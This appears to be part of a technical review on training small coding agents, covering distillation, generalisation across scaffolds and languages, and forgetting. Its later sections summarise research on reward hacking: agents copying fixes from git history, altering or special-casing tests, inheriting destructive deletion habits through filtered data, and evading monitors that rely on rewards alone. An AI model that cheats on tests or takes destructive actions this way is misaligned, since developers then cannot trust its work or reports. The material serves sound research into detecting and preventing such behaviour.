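The accusations matter for small coding agents because most of their open teachers come from the accused companies. Alibaba develops Qwen, Z.AI develops GLM, and Moonshot develops Kimi. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, a student of K3 learns partly from Claude, indirectly, and Anthropic paid for some of the training behind K3. The agencies similarly call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data.

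They recommend that American providers share information about suspected campaigns, detect unusual patterns of use, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could also affect legitimate researchers, because recording thousands of trajectories looks much like a distillation campaign. A wrongly suspected team might train on degraded answers without knowing it. Tests would catch some faulty patches, but not reasoning that the provider had deliberately made less useful.

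## Performance outside the training tasks

Developers trained most of the coding agents described so far on Python issues and tested them on other Python issues, usually in the same scaffold. Users may need an agent to work in another programming language or scaffold, or on harder or different tasks. Training can also weaken abilities the base model already had, such as mathematics. Researchers call this forgetting.

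### Other programming languages

Ludwig and colleagues trained SWE-HERO on Python trajectories only, then tested it on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in other languages.

| Agent | Verified | Multilingual | Multilingual as a share of Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-HERO-7B | 52.7% | 29.2% | 55% |
| SWE-HERO-14B | 60.8% | 37.5% | 62% |
| SWE-HERO-32B | 62.2% | 44.1% | 71% |
| The 32B agent without the execution-free first stage | 55.7% | 30.8% | 55% |
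| Qwen3-Coder-480B, the teacher | 69.6% | 54.7% | 79% |

The teacher also scores lower on Multilingual, so part of each drop is probably due to harder tasks. Larger students' scores drop less, perhaps because they learned more about other programming languages in pretraining.

Leaving out the first stage lowers the 32-billion-parameter agent's score on Multilingual by 13.3 points, about twice the drop on Verified. The difference is 40 tasks, more than five standard errors even if every task were a coin toss. Ludwig and colleagues credit the scale and breadth of the first stage. Another possible reason is that reading code to find a fault is similar work in any language, while the second stage teaches the student to write and run Python tests. The ability to run code adds 10.4 points to the teacher's score on Multilingual but only 1.9 to the largest student's, which fits this explanation.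 As on Verified, though, the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of trajectory from the effect of the number of trajectories.

### Why a new scaffold causes trouble

SFT raises the probability of the teacher's outputs only when the preceding record is in the training scaffold's format. A new scaffold changes both the format the student must write in and the text it reads. If the student writes a tool call in the old format, the new scaffold may fail to parse it, and the call won't run. Unfamiliar tool replies cause less obvious problems.

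SERA learned to use SWE-agent's tools. Shen and colleagues found that it performed much worse with another scaffold, or even with subtle differences in formatting. Tool results have to match the training data down to the whitespace and the layout of directory listings. Otherwise the agent can get stuck repeatedly checking an edit it has already made correctly.

Suppose the training scaffold always printed the changed lines after an edit, and a new one prints only "done". After the student fixes `parse_duration`, it has no training example of what to do next without seeing those lines. It opens the file to look for them, gets the contents in an unfamiliar layout, and checks again. This kind of covariate shift can occur even if the student makes no mistakes.

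To run SERA in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, Shen and colleagues wrote a program that translates tool names, file paths and results between the two.

### How much performance agents lose

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared four fine-tuned agents and their base models in four scaffolds, all on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, have a separate planning phase.

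| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Most of the OpenHands scores come from earlier publications, and Ludwig and colleagues list SERA's 54.2% under SWE-agent rather than OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% mainly because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls, which left most attempts without a valid action. A translation program like SERA's might recover much of the lost performance.

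Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because the untrained models' scores vary by fewer points. But the untrained Qwen3-32B's score drops by a larger percentage from its best scaffold to its worst (72%) than the fine-tuned SERA's does (51%). The fine-tuned agents beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and SWE-Lego gains more in mini-swe-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Fine-tuning in one scaffold therefore usually helps in others, but often by much less. The Nebius agent's gain, for example, shrinks from 24.5 points in OpenHands to 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

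They attribute this to each scaffold having its own way of planning, which the student also learns. They recorded 576 successful trajectories in Claude Code, in which the teacher, GLM-4.7, wrote a plan and then carried it out, and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. When both the original and the fine-tuned model wrote a plan before each attempt, the gains were 7.6, 5.2 and 2.0 points. The gains in OpenCode are within the variation between single runs.

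These results do not show that planning is what transferred to other tasks. Both training sets in *DCAS* contain plans, so ordinary Claude Code trajectories might have worked as well. Plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the untrained student's score from 42.8% to 57.8%, but the planner could first explore the repository for up to 500 turns. Its plans may have helped mostly by showing the student where the bug was.

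### Training on several scaffolds

One remedy is to record trajectories in more than one scaffold. For *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 107,000 trajectories from two teachers in the OpenHands and mini-swe-agent scaffolds. They compared their agent, after SFT but before RL, with two others. None of the three had trained in Kimi-CLI, Moonshot's command-line scaffold.

| Agent | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI | Multilingual, mini-swe-agent |
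|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | Invalid tool calls | Invalid tool calls | Invalid tool calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% | 28.7% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% | 51.0% |

The three agents look equally good in OpenHands, but only Orchard-SWE remains useful in Kimi-CLI, where it scores 19.3 points lower than in its best scaffold. SFT can therefore produce an agent that works in a scaffold it was not trained on.

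It is less certain that the second training scaffold made the difference. OpenSWE-32B starts from an older base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which may be worse at following new tool formats. Scale-SWE is a closer match to Orchard-SWE because their base models belong to the same family, but their teachers and training data also differ. Nex-N1 is a counterexample, because its developers trained it on many formats but it still scores only 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

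Developers of larger models have mixed trajectories from different scaffolds anyway. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent to the SFT data. The developers kept features specific to each scaffold, such as automatic reminders and ways of shortening the context, and found that the variety improved generalisation in internal evaluations.

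The problem also occurs outside repository work. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter SFT agent in an unfamiliar scaffold submitted a valid answer on only 17.7% of machine-learning tasks, compared with 83.9% for an agent trained in the paper's synthetic environments.

RL can also make an agent dependent on its scaffold, as FrogNano's smaller gain in mini-SWE-agent showed. One way to avoid this is to train the underlying skill without an agent loop. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that RL on code repair alone produced gains that carried over to different scaffolds.

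### Harder and different tasks

Imitation seems to transfer well to harder tasks of the same kind. The three SWE-Prime students gained an average of 11.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.6 on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

Transfer to a different kind of task is weaker. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, students did best on whichever benchmark resembled their training tasks. Orchard-SWE, which was trained on repository issues, solved 20.1% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while OpenSWE-32B solved none. Both ran in the Kimi-CLI scaffold, and OpenSWE-32B may have failed more because of its trouble with that scaffold than because of the tasks.

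### The same data on another base model

A data set that works well for one base model can do almost nothing for another. Training on SWE-smith's trajectories added roughly 26 points to Qwen 2.5-32B's score but only about one point to Qwen 3-32B's. The 26-point gain is estimated from untrained scores of 6% to 7%, which were measured in other scaffolds. Qwen 2.5-32B also reached a higher final score than Qwen 3-32B, as described earlier.

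The trajectories may mostly teach basics, such as valid tool calls, that Qwen 3 had already learned. This is a simpler explanation than unintended tuning to Qwen 2.5. Qwen 3 could still learn from the same teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since training on SERA's trajectories from that model raised its score by more than five points.

### An early comparison of forgetting: SWE-RL

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) compared how RL and SFT affect abilities unrelated to the training in *SWE-RL*. They started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and drew bug-fixing tasks from about 11 million GitHub pull requests. The model received an issue and the full text of several files, only some of which needed changes. It then reasoned about the bug and wrote its edits in a single response, without tools.

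The reward compares the model's patch P with the reference patch P*:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \dfrac{2M}{|P| + |P^*|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two patches. Suppose the maintainers' patch for `parse_duration` has 100 characters, the model's has 140, and 90 of them match. The reward is then (2 × 90)/(100 + 140), or 0.75. Like the reward in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, it needs no tests but undervalues correct fixes that are written differently from the maintainers' patch.

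The RL model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified when the scaffold generated 500 patches per task and chose one with the help of tests the model had written. With 20 patches per task, it scored 33.6%. In a simpler test, each model received the right files and wrote one patch. The RL model solved 34.8% of the tasks and the SFT model 29.6%. The original model solved 5.4%, largely because it rarely followed the required format.

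Wei and colleagues then tested all three on five other kinds of task.

| Task | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| Using libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4%, 29.1% | 25.7%, 24.3% | 28.4%, 29.1% |
| Predicting a program's input, output (CRUXEval) | 60.5%, 61.9% | 68.4%, 75.1% | 71.6%, 75.5% |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
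| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

RL improved the model on four of the five kinds of task and left library use unchanged. Wei and colleagues report that SFT made the model worse on average, but this depends on how the mathematics is graded. Averaged over the five kinds of task, SFT lowered the score by 1.3 points with strict grading and raised it by 0.7 with lenient grading. Much of the apparent loss in mathematics is therefore a failure to write the answer in the requested form. The losses on function writing and library use are only four to seven tasks each. RL raised the average score more than SFT did, by 5.4 points with strict grading and 3.8 with lenient grading.

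### Methods or data sets

In this comparison, the SFT model was trained on examples that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model being trained, had written itself, rather than on expert trajectories. For each issue, it received the correct patch and generated reasoning and edits that led to it. A filter then removed edits that were badly formatted or did not match the files. Wei and colleagues mixed the remaining examples with general and coding data from the original training of Llama 3.

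The two models therefore differed in training text as well as training method. The SFT model was trained to imitate explanations written with the answer already known, whereas the RL model had to find the answer itself. Mixing in the older Llama data may also have undone some of the later improvements in Llama 3.3. Only the RL objective included a penalty for moving away from the original model.

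*SWE-RL* is good evidence that RL on code repair need not damage other abilities, but it provides little evidence about SFT on a strong teacher's trajectories. A better test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on its own unaided successful trajectories and another on a teacher's, then compare both with RL.

### Changed rules in games and navigation

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether a model can follow a rule different from the one in training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to left and right.

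"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" compares further SFT with RL on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received some SFT. In the text version of the navigation task, accuracy under a rule not used in training rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with further SFT. In the card game, it rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with further SFT. The initial SFT was necessary because without it the model followed instructions too poorly for RL to work.

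The collapse in navigation resembles what happens when a coding agent is given new tool names, because the task is the same but the expected actions have different labels. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that such failures come largely from training with one fixed prompt. When the training prompts varied, SFT models followed new instructions well, and adding worked reasoning helped them with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Recording trajectories in several scaffolds similarly varies the training data for coding agents, and Orchard-SWE's results suggest this can work.

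### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain forgetting by how far training moves a model from its starting point. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using many settings of SFT and RL, then tested its earlier abilities. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by RL had forgotten less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well for both methods.

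RL tends to keep this distance small because it learns from the model's own outputs. Suppose a student already fixes `parse_duration` in one out of five attempts. RL makes those successful attempts more likely and otherwise changes little about how the student works. SFT on a teacher's trajectory also trains the student to imitate the teacher's wording and order of work, even where the student's own would have done equally well.

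A small experiment with images of digits supports this account. The new task accepted any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many solutions were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct solution was closest to the original model and trained a model on it with SFT. This model forgot even less than the RL model, so SFT itself does not cause the forgetting. In another comparison, a model that learned only from its own current successes, without penalties for failures, forgot about as much as one trained with full RL.

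*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own outputs, and finds that the penalty for moving away from the original model is not the cause. Slightly out-of-date outputs also work, so the benefit can be obtained with less compute. If this holds for code repair, the difference in training text explains the *SWE-RL* results better than the penalty does. The same model wrote the SFT examples, but it would not have written them without seeing the answer.

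None of these four papers on rules and forgetting trained agents on repositories, and *SWE-RL* trained a model that writes one patch without using tools. For coding agents, researchers have directly measured transfer between languages and scaffolds, but the link between forgetting and distance is still a prediction. If it holds, rejection fine-tuning should preserve more of a model's other abilities than distillation from a teacher. RL after SFT may also come too late to prevent forgetting, because the teacher's trajectories have already moved the model. Developers could check both by running the same tests of unrelated abilities before training and after each stage.

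## Cheating and other behaviour copied from the teacher

A student trained on a teacher's trajectories learns to imitate everything in them, including habits the developer did not want. Ludwig and colleagues warn that their SWE-HERO agents have probably inherited the biases, stylistic preferences and systematic errors of their teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The most obvious unwanted habit is cheating, as when a teacher looks up the fix in the repository's history or alters the tests instead of repairing the code.

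### Keeping cheating out of the trajectories

While recording trajectories for SWE-Lego, Tao and colleagues noticed that their teacher sometimes read the Git history to find the fix. In one case, it searched Django's commit messages for a keyword. On a sample of 100 tasks, cleaning the history as described earlier lowered the share of valid trajectories from 31% to 30% and raised the average number of turns from 61.8 to 62.5.

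The drop is a single task, which noise could easily produce, so the teacher may rarely have gained from cheating. But if that one success did depend on the history, it was one of 31 that would have entered the training set, or about 3%. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that students learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, when only 1% of the distillation data contained it. Later RL amplified the habit and spread it beyond the original kind of task. The study used an environment that checks separately whether a model passes the tests and whether it gets the mathematics right. Its models solved mathematical problems rather than repository issues, so the 1% figure may not carry over, but cleaning the history removes so little data that there is no reason to skip it.

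Ludwig and colleagues remove later tags and branches as well as commits. They also discard any trajectory in which the teacher edits a file that the task's tests change. A program can apply this rule to a million trajectories without judging the teacher's intentions. However, it also discards trajectories in which the teacher adds a sensible new test to one of those files, and it misses cheating in the code itself. For example, a teacher could make `parse_duration` return 5400 whenever the input is exactly "1h 30m" without touching the history or the tests.

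For SWE-Master, Song and colleagues also applied their block on `git log` and `git show` while recording teachers and during RL. An agent that tries either command gets a warning instead. The block is easy to set up but leaves other routes open, such as `git diff`, which Tao and colleagues list among the commands an agent can use to copy a fix.

When Song and colleagues lifted the block for the benchmark, they also counted how often their 32-billion-parameter agents tried to cheat.

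| Agent | Tasks with an attempt to find the fix | Resolve rate on those tasks | Resolve rate on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 51 of 500 | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| After SFT and RL | 28 of 500 | 57.1% | 58.4% |

The attempts brought no visible advantage. Besides the lack of practice mentioned earlier, this may be because the agents looked for a fix to copy mainly on harder tasks, or found none.

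The number of attempts is more informative. The SFT agent tried blocked commands on a tenth of the tasks, although its teachers could never use them successfully. The filters that Song and colleagues describe remove malformed tool calls but not blocked ones, so the student may have copied its teachers' failed attempts. RL then cut the number from 51 to 28, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. During RL, a blocked command used up a turn and brought no reward, which probably made the agent less likely to try one. SFT gives no such feedback, because the student learns to copy commands without running them.

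### Cheating learned from honest answers

Developers who filter this way assume that a trajectory without cheating is safe to copy. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using short programming problems that GPT-4o-mini answered in a single response. Each prompt included the test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, a test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the faulty one.

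The team first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem and used a language model to judge which were honest, keeping only those. They then checked many by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.

GPT-4o-mini cheated less after training on these examples when they kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. When the team deleted the instruction from the examples, training made the model cheat more on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it learned from was honest.

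The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one text, the model considered working around the incorrect expectations, then decided to write the correct logic first. When the student trains on such texts without the instruction in the prompt, it learns to consider these workarounds without being told to.

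The same 146 examples raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly.

They say this effect is almost certainly not why today's frontier models cheat, and they observed it only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it. But pipelines for training agents can combine the same elements. For example, the teacher in *RS-Claw-Evolution* works with hints that the pipeline deletes before training the student. Hints about a solution don't encourage cheating, but a prompt that puts heavy pressure on the teacher to pass the tests could cause similar trouble. A developer who removes part of the teacher's prompt should therefore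 check the reasoning as well as the final patch.

### Habits that pass through filtered trajectories

A student may even pick up a habit that no reader could find in its training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that students acquired a teacher's preference when trained on unrelated text the teacher had written, such as sequences of numbers. This happened mainly when the student and teacher shared a base model.

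*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested for the same effect in agents that use tools. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deletion was the right action, which gave it a habit of deleting things. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe". The researchers trained the student, another copy of the original Llama-3.1-8B, only on the remaining plans.

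Each test task, such as responding to an account with unusual login activity, allowed either a destructive or a harmless action. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of this increase came from the shortness of the training plans rather than from a preference for deletion, because students that learned from such short plans tended to commit to one action immediately. A student whose teacher had learned reversible actions, on the same tasks and in the same format, still chose destructive actions 6.9% of the time.

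In a more realistic version, the agents could investigate before acting, and the environment carried out their actions.

| Agent | Destructive action first | Episodes that end in irreversible destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher with the deletion habit | 24.9% | 33.9% |

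The last student differs sharply from both controls, so the teacher's habit evidently passed through the filter. The strength of the effect is much less certain, because in the simpler test three students trained with different random seeds chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, students disobeyed in 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition.

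A language model did no better as a filter. It correctly flagged all five destructive plans in a small trial, but found only one bad plan among the 1,200 it checked. Students trained on what remained chose destructive actions as often as before.

Dang and colleagues could not identify how the habit passes from teacher to student. One possibility is that the keyword filter itself creates a signal. The biased teacher proposed deletion so often that the filter removed every plan for some of the 60 harmless tasks, and in one run only 22 tasks remained. An auditor who reads one plan at a time would not see these gaps. But the habit also passed between larger models for which the filter kept most plans, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

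It is also unclear how much of this applies to repository work. The teacher's habit was deliberate, and the students trained on an average of only 145 plans of about eleven words each. On Terminal-Bench, students of a teacher that gave files overly broad permissions did the same first on 2 of 26 tasks, while the untrained model did so on none. Dang and colleagues consider two cases too few to count as evidence.

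Many of the coding agents described earlier, such as SERA, also have a different base model from their teacher. In the deletion experiment, a Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2%, but with one of the three seeds the rate was well below the untrained model's. If a shared base model matters as much as Cloud and colleagues found, the risk is greater for developers who train several specialists from one model and then distil them into another copy of it.

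### Exploits that reinforcement learning discovers

RL needs no teacher's trajectories, so the model doesn't copy a teacher's bad habits, but it can learn to cheat on its own. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment built to encourage cheating, with 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. An honest solution fails, but a model can still earn the reward by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

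Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a problem, seven honest and one that ends the program early. Under the leave-one-out rule described earlier, the cheating attempt has an advantage of +1 and each honest attempt has −1/7. RL therefore makes the cheat more likely and honest work less likely, so the next batch will probably contain more cheating. Filtered SFT would also copy the cheat if it appeared in the recordings, but its data set is fixed, so the share of cheating examples would not grow as training continues.

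Learning to cheat may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports this in a model that learned to cheat during RL on coding tasks. The mitigations it examines include further training on ordinary, well-behaved conversations and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed on these tasks. Inoculation prompting is meant to make the model treat cheating as following instructions and not as a sign of what kind of assistant it is.

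Inoculation prompting is roughly the reverse of what Azarbal and colleagues did. They deleted an instruction that encouraged cheating, and cheating rose. In both cases, what the model learns from an answer depends on the prompt paired with it during training.

Neither mitigation is fully reliable. Anthropic's researchers found that their model still misbehaved in some contexts after the further training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested similar remedies with SFT on chat models. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%.

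Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code. After inoculation prompting, sentences similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when a model trained on its own outputs or when the data included reasoning, both of which make SFT more like RL.

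None of these models was a coding agent, but the result shows that imitation can also cause emergent misalignment if the data contain enough bad examples. Coding agents almost always work in a context that resembles code, so a trigger of this kind would be present most of the time.

*Shallow Beliefs* tried another remedy, training the model before RL on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. This training did not prevent emergent misalignment.

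### Auditing a data set and watching a training run

A developer can inspect an SFT data set before training the student, delete what is wrong and check again. Recent data sets are so large that most of the checking has to be automated. At five minutes each, SWE-ZERO's 300,000 trajectories would take a person 25,000 hours to read.

Reading a random sample is more practical. If 1% of trajectories contain a recognisable form of cheating, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At five minutes each, reading them takes 25 hours. If only 0.1% contain it, the sample must be about 3,000 for the same chance. The examples found can then be used to build an automatic filter, much as SWE-Lego cleaned the Git history after its teacher was seen using it. However, sampling can't reveal the kind of habit that Dang and colleagues studied, because no single trajectory shows it.

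The volume of text in RL can be similar. FrogNano's training, for example, took 256,000 rollouts. But the model changes throughout training, so finding no cheating in a sample from the first hundred updates is weak evidence about the last hundred. The developer has to check the tasks and the reward beforehand and keep sampling rollouts during the run. The advantage is that closing a loophole in the environment removes the reward for using it, and further training can then weaken the habit.

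*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the reward can rise while cheating becomes more common, and proves that the training record alone, including the prompts, responses, test results and gradients, is not enough to detect the cheating. Suppose two patches for `parse_duration` pass every test, one by fixing the pattern and the other by special-casing the tested inputs. Both receive the same reward. Training would have gone exactly the same way if the special-cased patch were the correct one, so a monitor with no other information about correctness cannot tell which patch is correct.

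Monitoring can still help despite the proof, because a reviewer who reads the patch alongside the issue has information that the test results don't contain. The limit in the proof also applies to SFT data filtered only by whether the tests passed, since that filter would keep both patches.

A developer needs a reference point other than the reward to tell whether an intervention against cheating works during RL. *Steering RL Training* tests several interventions in an environment with a known loophole and compares the results with a model trained by RL in the same environment with the loophole closed. A successful intervention should reduce the rate of cheating to that model's level.

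With either method, a developer can also test the finished agent. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspection of the data. SWE-Master's developers ran a similar test on coding agents when they unblocked the Git commands. Their SFT agent tried to find the fix on 51 tasks, but its score barely changed, so they could not have detected these attempts from the score alone.
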